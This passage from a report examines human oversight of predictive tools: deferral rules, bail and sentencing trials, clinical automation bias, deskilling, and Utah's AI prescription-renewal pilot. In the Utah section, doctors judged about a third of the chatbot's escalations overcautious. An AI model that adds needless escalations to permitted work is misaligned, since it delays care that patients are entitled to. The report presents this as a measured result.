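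In a US test with another developer's model, CoDoC raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 84.5% to 90.9% and halved the number of human readings. It caught the same share of cancers as the radiologists, 96.7%. But the test set contained only about thirty cancers, so one more missed case would have lowered that figure by about three percentage points.

The tuberculosis results show when deferral can't help. Five commercial models and a group of radiologists read chest X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the models, but did not improve on the two most accurate ones. To check whether a better rule existed, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it choose up to ten separate score ranges for deferral. Even then, it gained almost nothing. For those two models,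 there was hardly any range of scores where asking the radiologists would have improved the results, though a rule that used more than the score might still have found some cases worth passing on.

All of these tests were simulations that used past readings. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers worked on CoDoC, described the settings as "hypothetical". No clinician in the tests worked through a list of cases that the system had selected.

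### Testing whether experts know something the model cannot see

Before designing a deferral rule, a hospital might want to know whether its doctors have useful information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's isn't enough to establish this, because a doctor may notice that a patient looks grey, which the record doesn't show, but weigh the blood tests so badly that the model still makes fewer errors. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that can detect such a doctor's extra information.

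Suppose two ward patients have identical records, and a nurse is worried about only one of them, who then gets worse. If she was only guessing, she was just as likely to have picked the other patient. The test collects many pairs of patients with identical or very similar records, randomly swaps the staff's judgments within pairs, counts the errors, and repeats this many times. If the real judgments contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the staff are probably using information from outside the record. Statistically, the test looks for evidence against the hypothesis that the outcome and the expert's prediction are independent once the recorded facts are known. This is close to what Meehl wanted, a count of how often people are right about exceptions.

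In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) developed the idea using data on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula that uses nine facts such as pulse and haemoglobin, estimates the risk that a patient will need admission. A patient counted as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

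The physicians admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed it and sent home 24% of those who didn't. Admitting everyone whom the formula scored above 1 would have changed those figures to 98% and 33%. The formula would have avoided more admissions of patients who didn't need it, but missed slightly more patients who did. Yet among patients with the same score, the physicians' decisions still helped to predict who would have a bad outcome.

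The researchers then sorted the patients into seven groups. Within each group, a simple decision tree asking at most three questions could not usefully separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The physicians' decisions were still informative within these groups. But adding those decisions to the prediction for every patient reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could have been due to chance. The physicians' knowledge seems to have mattered mainly for some patients, which is a reason to consult them about those patients rather than about everyone.

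A hospital could admit everyone in a group, discharge everyone or ask the physician. One policy consulted physicians about a single group and automated 86% of decisions. It reduced unnecessary admissions from 77.0% to 53.6% of the patients who didn't need a bed, but admitted only 97.4% of those who did. Alur and colleagues warn that this may be unsuitable for real use, because clinical guidelines set a minimum of 99%. A more cautious policy automatically admitted the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients. Its results were identical to the physicians', because they had admitted all of those patients too.

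The study shows that the physicians knew something that simple trees could not extract from the formula's inputs, but a model that reads their free-text notes might recover part of it. The outcome measure may also overstate the physicians' accuracy, since a patient who went home and never returned counts as a correct discharge even if a specialist would have treated the bleeding in hospital. Alur and colleagues argue that tracking readmissions and having specialists make the treatment decisions substantially reduce this problem.

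### What the method assumes

To divide cases well, an institution needs to know how often its own people are wrong on each kind of case. The eye study had several doctors' grades and an agreed answer for every image. A county court has only one judge per defendant and, because of selective labels, can't tell how often she was wrong to jail someone. Liu and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions buy tools because they lack the data or staff to build their own. Those courts will also struggle to measure their judges' errors. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, on training when some of the experts' answers are missing and on controlling how much work each expert receives. Methods that fill in missing judgments would not supply the outcomes the court lacks.

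The method also assumes that error rates stay the same. Suppose the hospital in the worked example buys a new scanner, and the model's error rate on easy cases rises from 1% to 5%. The division that had been best would then make 57 errors instead of 29, more than people make alone. No person looks at the easy cases, so the hospital may not notice unless staff check a random sample of them. Dvijotham and colleagues found that a diagnostic model did worse on a new US population, but that CoDoC could still beat both the model and the readers after training on local cases with known outcomes. The staff can also change, and recent theoretical work, including *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), addresses this problem.

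Comparing error counts makes sense only if the errors are similarly serious. Suppose the model's 7 errors on easy cases are all missed illnesses and the people's 21 are all false alarms. If a missed illness is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, people should take the easy cases after all.

Higher average accuracy can come with more errors of one kind, as a legal experiment shows. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained software to decide when to show someone a defendant's risk score. The 1,096 participants, who were online workers rather than judges, predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release. Those who saw the score only when the software predicted it would help were slightly more accurate on average than those who always saw it. They wrongly predicted a violation for 23% of the defendants who complied, compared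 with 38% in the other group. But they failed to predict 51% of the actual violations, compared with 42%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against missed hearings and new crimes.

Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers are as accurate on a list of hard cases as they were when hard and easy cases were mixed. They might do better, because they have more time for each case, or worse, because the work is more tiring and they see fewer normal cases for comparison. In the worked example, if their error rate on hard cases rose from 10% to 25%, each review would avoid only 0.05 errors, which is the break-even point. At 30%, the reviewers would be no more accurate than the model. A hospital can't tell from past readings which way the rate would move, so it would have to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases the software sends them.

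## Does a human check correct the model's mistakes?

Under a deferral rule, people see only some of the cases. Many courts and hospitals instead have a person review every case and accept or override the tool's recommendation. They hope this person will catch the tool's mistakes, but the person can also override correct recommendations.

Suppose each case has two possible answers and the model gets a share *e* of them wrong. The reviewer overrides a share *h* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones. The final error rate is

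*e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*,

so the check reduces errors only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. Take a reviewer who overrides 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the model makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, she corrects 80 and adds 40, which leaves 160. If the model makes only 50 errors, she corrects 20 and adds about 48, so the total rises to about 78. A more accurate model therefore needs a more selective reviewer, because it offers fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

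### Pairs against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, software alone and the two together. The researchers reported differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People using the software did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

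An institution could use the second result only if it knew beforehand which of the two was better. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one that benefited more from luck.

People working with software did better than people alone when the people were more accurate than the software (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the software alone when the software was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows both results, with software that was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at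 a task are also good at telling when to trust the software. The two cases fit that explanation, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

Pairs showed a loss in performance when they had to choose among fixed options, as most users of predictive tools do. They showed a gain on open-ended work such as writing, although it could have been due to chance. Showing people the software's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output. Only three experiments assigned people and software separate parts of the task in advance.

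Newer software has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People working with software again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the software by itself. Pairs did better where people and software handled different parts of the work, but the researchers call this finding exploratory. AI agents did the review's searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

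Medical studies often leave out a comparison with the software alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies in which clinicians caught 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it. Among patients without cancer, they correctly cleared 82% without AI and 87% with it. The overall difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear improvement would show only that the software helped the doctors. To tell whether the doctors corrected the software, we would also need to know how the software performed alone.

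### The Dane County trial

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers make that three-way comparison on real cases. People arrested there appear before a commissioner, a judicial officer who releases them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores, from 1 to 6, their risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula, which reflects local policy, turns those scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers saw the tool's output in only half of the hearings, which researchers selected at random.

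Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the tool's output and 58% when the commissioner did not. But the researchers found no significant difference in new criminal activity, which followed in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it, or in missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

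The study offers two tentative explanations. The scores only weakly separated risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail seems to have had little effect. The study estimates that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions could not have improved the outcomes much.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone, using interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

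| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Judge had not seen the tool's output | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the tool chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who saw the tool's output went against it in about a quarter of cases, usually because the tool was harsher than they were. To find out whether the judges were right, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, the same problem of missing outcomes as in the New York bail study.

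Random selection solves this for the first comparison, because the two sets of hearings should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 in every 1,000 would. If judges without the tool give signature bonds to 500 of those 700 and judges with it give them to 520, 20 more people avoid needless cash bail. The 700 cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other, so the researchers don't need to know it. In the real data, they found that seeing the tool's output did not significantly change the judges' error rate.

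The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, but the researchers had its recommendation for every case. When the tool recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, they could see how the defendant behaved after release. When only the judge chose cash bail, they calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. On that basis, the tool alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and its decisions were harsher than the judges' too.

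The tool probably failed partly because of its threshold for recommending cash bail. It recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, but only 5% of people went on to commit a new violent crime, so many of its recommendations were necessarily needless by that standard. The result also depends on how the errors are weighted. For missed hearings, the judge did better than the tool if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then fails to appear. At lower weights the data were inconclusive, and the tool did not do better than the judge at any weight the researchers tried.

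These figures cover one county and one tool, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method rather than as the trial's final results. An earlier analysis of preliminary data by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the tool made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. Other courts seem to have had similar experiences. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

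### Why judges in Virginia departed from the scores

In Dane County the judges' overrides seem to have spared people needless bail. Judges can also use overrides for aims unrelated to prediction. In the early 2000s Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison, but judges could ignore the score.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation against prison. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score influenced judges, yet they followed fewer than half of the recommendations against prison. Overall imprisonment for nonviolent offenders did not change, and the researchers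 found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Many of the overrides favoured young defendants. Youth raises the risk score because it is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason to blame someone less. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The actual rise was 4 points. Sparing a high-risk nineteen-year-old is a mistake if only reoffending counts, but it may be right if the sentence should also reflect blame. In the later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) take the pattern as a sign that judges had "alternative objectives". The 2019 paper adds that earlier research, including the New York bail study, may therefore have overestimated how often judges mispredict.

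Some departures from the score are harder to defend. In the courts that relied on the score most, racial disparities grew after its introduction, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

### Wrong advice and fading skill

Judges in both places resisted the tool fairly often. Doctors may be more trusting, and the usual worry about them is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should have corrected it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 US clinicians to work out why patients were struggling to breathe, using written records and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some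 with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and some with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately skewed, for instance to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body-mass index.

Without AI the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while the skewed one lowered it by about 11. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation in the form of an image marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the skewed model, even though they often pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Each clinician saw only a few cases online and never learned whether their answers were right. A doctor who works with a badly skewed model for months might start to notice the skew.

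People can also replace a good estimate of their own with a worse one after seeing the model's. Noti and Chen re-examined an earlier experiment in which online workers estimated a defendant's risk, saw a model's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was better than the model's. In about a third of those cases, seeing the model's estimate made the person's answer worse.

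Doctors may also lose the skill they need to check the software. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only the procedures they did without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

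The fall persisted after statistical adjustment, but the study by Budzyń and colleagues was not randomised. The mix of patients who had procedures without AI, the season or the doctors' workload may have changed after the software was introduced.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with similar software. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment the last figure did not differ significantly from the first. The software helped the less experienced doctors while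 they had it, but neither group clearly gained or lost skill.

The Norwegian trial weakens the case for rapid deskilling but does not rule it out. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, close to the Polish result. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The order of the phases was the same for everyone, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect. The Polish doctors still had the software for some of their procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it and may have become more watchful as a result.

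### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that people catch a tool's mistakes comes from outside medicine and the courts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

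The workers had no warning of the fault, but they had other evidence, such as what the caller had told them. In the formula above, *h* was greater than *f*. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the workers reduced the total number of errors, because that also depends on how many right scores they overrode. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the tool's intended output, which may itself have been a poor guide to the child's safety.

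Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions by the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than those about white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The smaller gap does not by itself show good judgment, since random overrides would have narrowed it too. In interviews, however, the workers described considering the family's whole situation and allowing for the tool's known weaknesses. Neither study could establish how many of the children whose cases the county closed were in danger.

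### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks lawmakers rely far too much on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for some human check. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, so the policies give false assurance. That assurance also does harm, because an agency can point to the clerk who reviews a flawed tool's output instead of having to defend the tool. If something goes wrong, the clerk takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the tool or the company that built it.

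Green opposes letting software decide alone. He wants agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. They would then submit this case to public review.

The evidence for his first claim is mixed. Clinicians followed the skewed model and participants failed to spot fake reviews, but the hotline workers resisted faulty scores. His second claim is about politics rather than psychology, and none of the experiments above tests it. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether agencies adopt worse tools when a rule requires a human check.

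Defenders of oversight can argue that many of these failures come from reviewers' poor working conditions. On this view, a human check works when reviewers have enough time, information the model lacks, the authority to override it, and feedback on their decisions. The evidence that these conditions help is uneven.

Feedback looks promising, but researchers have hardly tested it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included feedback, and none varied it experimentally. With feedback, human-AI pairs tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they tended to do slightly worse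 (*g* = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was clearest when the AI's output came with an explanation. Pairs then did clearly worse without feedback (*g* = −0.31) and possibly better with it (*g* = 0.30), though the second figure rests on just 24 comparisons. Doctors can often get a biopsy result within days, but a judge may wait months to hear whether someone she released came to court.

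The case for independent information rests mostly on studies without random assignment, such as the one in Allegheny County. Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's is one way to protect such information. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians consulted a customised chatbot either before or after making their own diagnosis. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, those who consulted it before scored 9.9 percentage points higher and those who consulted it after scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could have been due to chance. The trial measured overall diagnostic performance, but committing first might matter more when the advice is wrong.

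There is some direct experimental evidence that more time helps people correct a model's mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that online participants were less likely to stick with a model's wrong answer if they had more seconds per case. How often advice appears may also matter. In Noti and Chen's bail experiment, participants who saw the model's estimate every time accepted it in 31% of cases, while those who saw it only occasionally, at random, accepted it in 68%. Participants gave rare advice more weight, which is useful if the advice is good but dangerous if it is wrong.

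None of these studies randomly varied reviewers' authority, and reviewers who had plenty of it used it in different ways. Virginia's judges used it partly to be lenient towards young people. In an earlier employment-service pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored recommendations about which programme would help a jobseeker. Authority lets a reviewer correct the model, but she also needs a way to know when to use it. None of these trials compared reviewers who had all four conditions with reviewers who had none. Under Green's proposal, an agency that relies on a human check would have to produce that kind of evidence before using the tool.

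## Which clinical decisions have been handed to software?

Clinics and insurers have handed different decisions to software in four well-documented cases. A US eye test uses software, rather than a doctor, to read patients' photographs and tell them whether to see a specialist. A Swedish breast-screening trial let software decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Utah is testing a chatbot that renews prescriptions. Some US insurers have used software forecasts of recovery time when deciding how long to pay for nursing care.

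| Case | What the software settles | What goes to a person | Who set the limits | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Whether the patient needs a specialist | Positive results | The US device regulator, on the maker's application | A trial against expert grading |
| Breast screening | Whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram | Every mammogram | The researchers | A randomised trial that counted missed cancers |
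| Prescription renewal | Whether to renew, once early review ends | Cases outside the rules, or any case on request | A state office and the company | Agreement with reviewing doctors |
| Length of nursing care | In dispute | Every coverage decision, according to the insurer | The insurer, within federal rules | Denial rates, appeals and a lawsuit |

### Eye screening without a doctor

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR to look for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in Raghu and colleagues' experiment. It was the first device the agency had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to a specialist. Otherwise it advises another test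 in 12 months.

The FDA authorised the test only for people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It warned against testing pregnant patients, in whom the disease can progress quickly, and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The software doesn't choose a treatment or screen for other eye diseases.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the study behind the authorisation. Abràmoff, the first author, founded the company. The study compared the software's results for 819 people in primary care with the assessments of an independent reading centre, which had more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%.

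Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients and 100 of them have the disease. At those rates, the software would refer 87 of the 100, along with about 84 people who didn't need a referral. The other 13 would be advised to come back in a year, and no doctor would look at their photographs.

Other products have done worse outside their makers' own trials. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven retinopathy algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans, and the share of cases detected ranged from 51% to 86%, depending on the algorithm. They withheld the companies' names, so readers can't tell which products had the low figures.

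The case for the eye test rests partly on the fact that many people with diabetes never see an eye doctor. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to an AI test at their diabetes clinic or a referral for an ordinary eye exam. These patients were younger than the FDA's authorisation covers. Everyone in the first group completed the test, while only 22% of the second group had an exam within six months. Of the patients the software flagged, 64% went on to see a specialist. A test that misses one case in eight is much better than no exam, though it is a poor substitute for a good eye doctor. Neither study measured whether patients kept more of their sight.

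### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden automated much less. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software could therefore remove the second reading, but it couldn't clear a woman by itself.

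Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists detected 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, in groups of almost equal size. With the software, they did 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692). The share of women they called back needlessly was about the same (1.5% with the software and 1.4% without it).

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. A better test of safety is the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, since the data are compatible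 with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

This trial is stronger evidence than the simulations of CoDoC, because radiologists used the software on real patients and the researchers waited to see which cancers the radiologists had missed. But the software also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, so the trial can't separate the effect of those marks from the effect of sending fewer images to a second reader. The trial didn't test what would happen if the software cleared the low-scoring mammograms without any reader.

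### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot goes further because the software can authorise a treatment. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for companies that want to test AI products. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic, a start-up that runs a medical chatbot, and the company began renewing prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

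The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves her identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, changes in health and any blood tests the drug requires. It may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

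The contract's list includes drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the total at 192. The contract excludes controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds pain-management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables to the exclusions, but the contract's list includes painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen.

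The software must pass a request to a doctor if the network shows a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, the case falls outside the guidelines, or her condition suggests a complication. She can also ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can send a renewal back for review. If the software can't verify her identity or prescription, she gets an email address for technical support. These rules are fixed, unlike the deferral rules that researchers derive by comparing the model's errors with the doctors'. The contract doesn't require anyone to measure how often doctors make mistakes when renewing the same drugs.

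Oversight loosens in three phases. Doctors review the first 250 cases before the prescription goes out, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then 5–10% each month. The contract sets the first phase at 250 patients across the whole pilot, but Becker's Hospital Review and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) both describe 250 in each group of drugs. The contract lists at least nine groups, so counting by group would require at least 2,250 reviews before prescriptions go out.

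### What the Utah figures show

Utah released the first results of its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They judged 31% of the escalations overcautious, but the state said such caution was welcome in a new system.

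In six or seven of every 100 cases, the software would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted to know more first. The doctor could stop those prescriptions in Phase One, but in the later phases they would already have gone to the pharmacy. A doctor's request for a blood test doesn't show that the renewal would do harm, and the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman notes that the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

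Agreement is also a weak test of safety because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they couldn't notice what it had failed to ask. And because they were approving a recommendation already in front of them, automation bias may have made them more likely to agree.

Later figures look less favourable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of that report, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is less than 26%, well below the 72% in the May results. The two rates may not be comparable, because the May results describe cases that ended in a recommendation or an escalation, while the later total may include people who gave up, asked for a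 drug that wasn't on the list or failed the identity check.

Ten volunteer clinicians have been reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That is a little over 2% if the reviews covered all of the nearly 600 completed renewals, and more if they covered fewer.

Doctronic has publicly claimed more favorable results, with 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Before the launch, it cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-wrote that study, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from checking an old prescription. One founder told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review, but the state's figures don't support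 so strong a claim.

Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, found no plans for an independent evaluation of Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilot, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In June the state was still "exploring" a role for outside auditors, it told *Reason* (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026).

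The pilot's current phase is unclear. State officials placed it in Phase One in April. If the Phase One limit is 250 patients in total, the pilot has probably passed it. If the limit is 250 completed renewals in each drug group, at most two groups could have reached Phase Two, because there were fewer than 600 renewals overall. The contract's first year ended in October 2026, with one extension possible. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open in November, so the state has presumably extended the contract.

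The information the software has about a patient may matter more than the phase. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Without that access, an escalation rule can't respond to an abnormal result that the patient doesn't mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to health records, and weighed the advantages against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The comparison is fair because many doctors renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, though a patient's regular doctor can at least check the records.

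### The dispute with the licensing board

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, had no part in setting these limits. In a letter of April 20, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had heard about the agreement only when the system was "already live and available for use" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signatories argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years. They asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion.

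The letter followed a tense meeting in March. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that board members objected to particular drugs on the list and asked who would be liable for mistakes. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told them that individual doctors couldn't opt their patients out. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

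State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it went out, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that it now included many of the safeguards those professionals had suggested. They also noted that the board's role was advisory and objected that it had written its letter outside a public meeting. They invited board members to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The department separately told KUER that the law hadn't required it to consult the board.

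The officials' main argument was sound for Phase One but barely applies to the later phases, in which no doctor sees a prescription before it goes out. They also didn't disclose what the earlier medical reviewers had concluded overall. The contract entitled the board to a share of the results, so the state had planned to inform the board about the pilot but not to involve it in the design.

The board gained some influence afterwards. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. Another company, Nolla Health, met with the board before the state approved its pilot, in which AI writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews. That pilot began in October 2026, when the state approved two more companies, one of which also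 plans to renew prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes similar phased review for these two companies. In under a year, the state went from letting software renew a doctor's prescription to letting it write the first one, though only for low-risk drugs.

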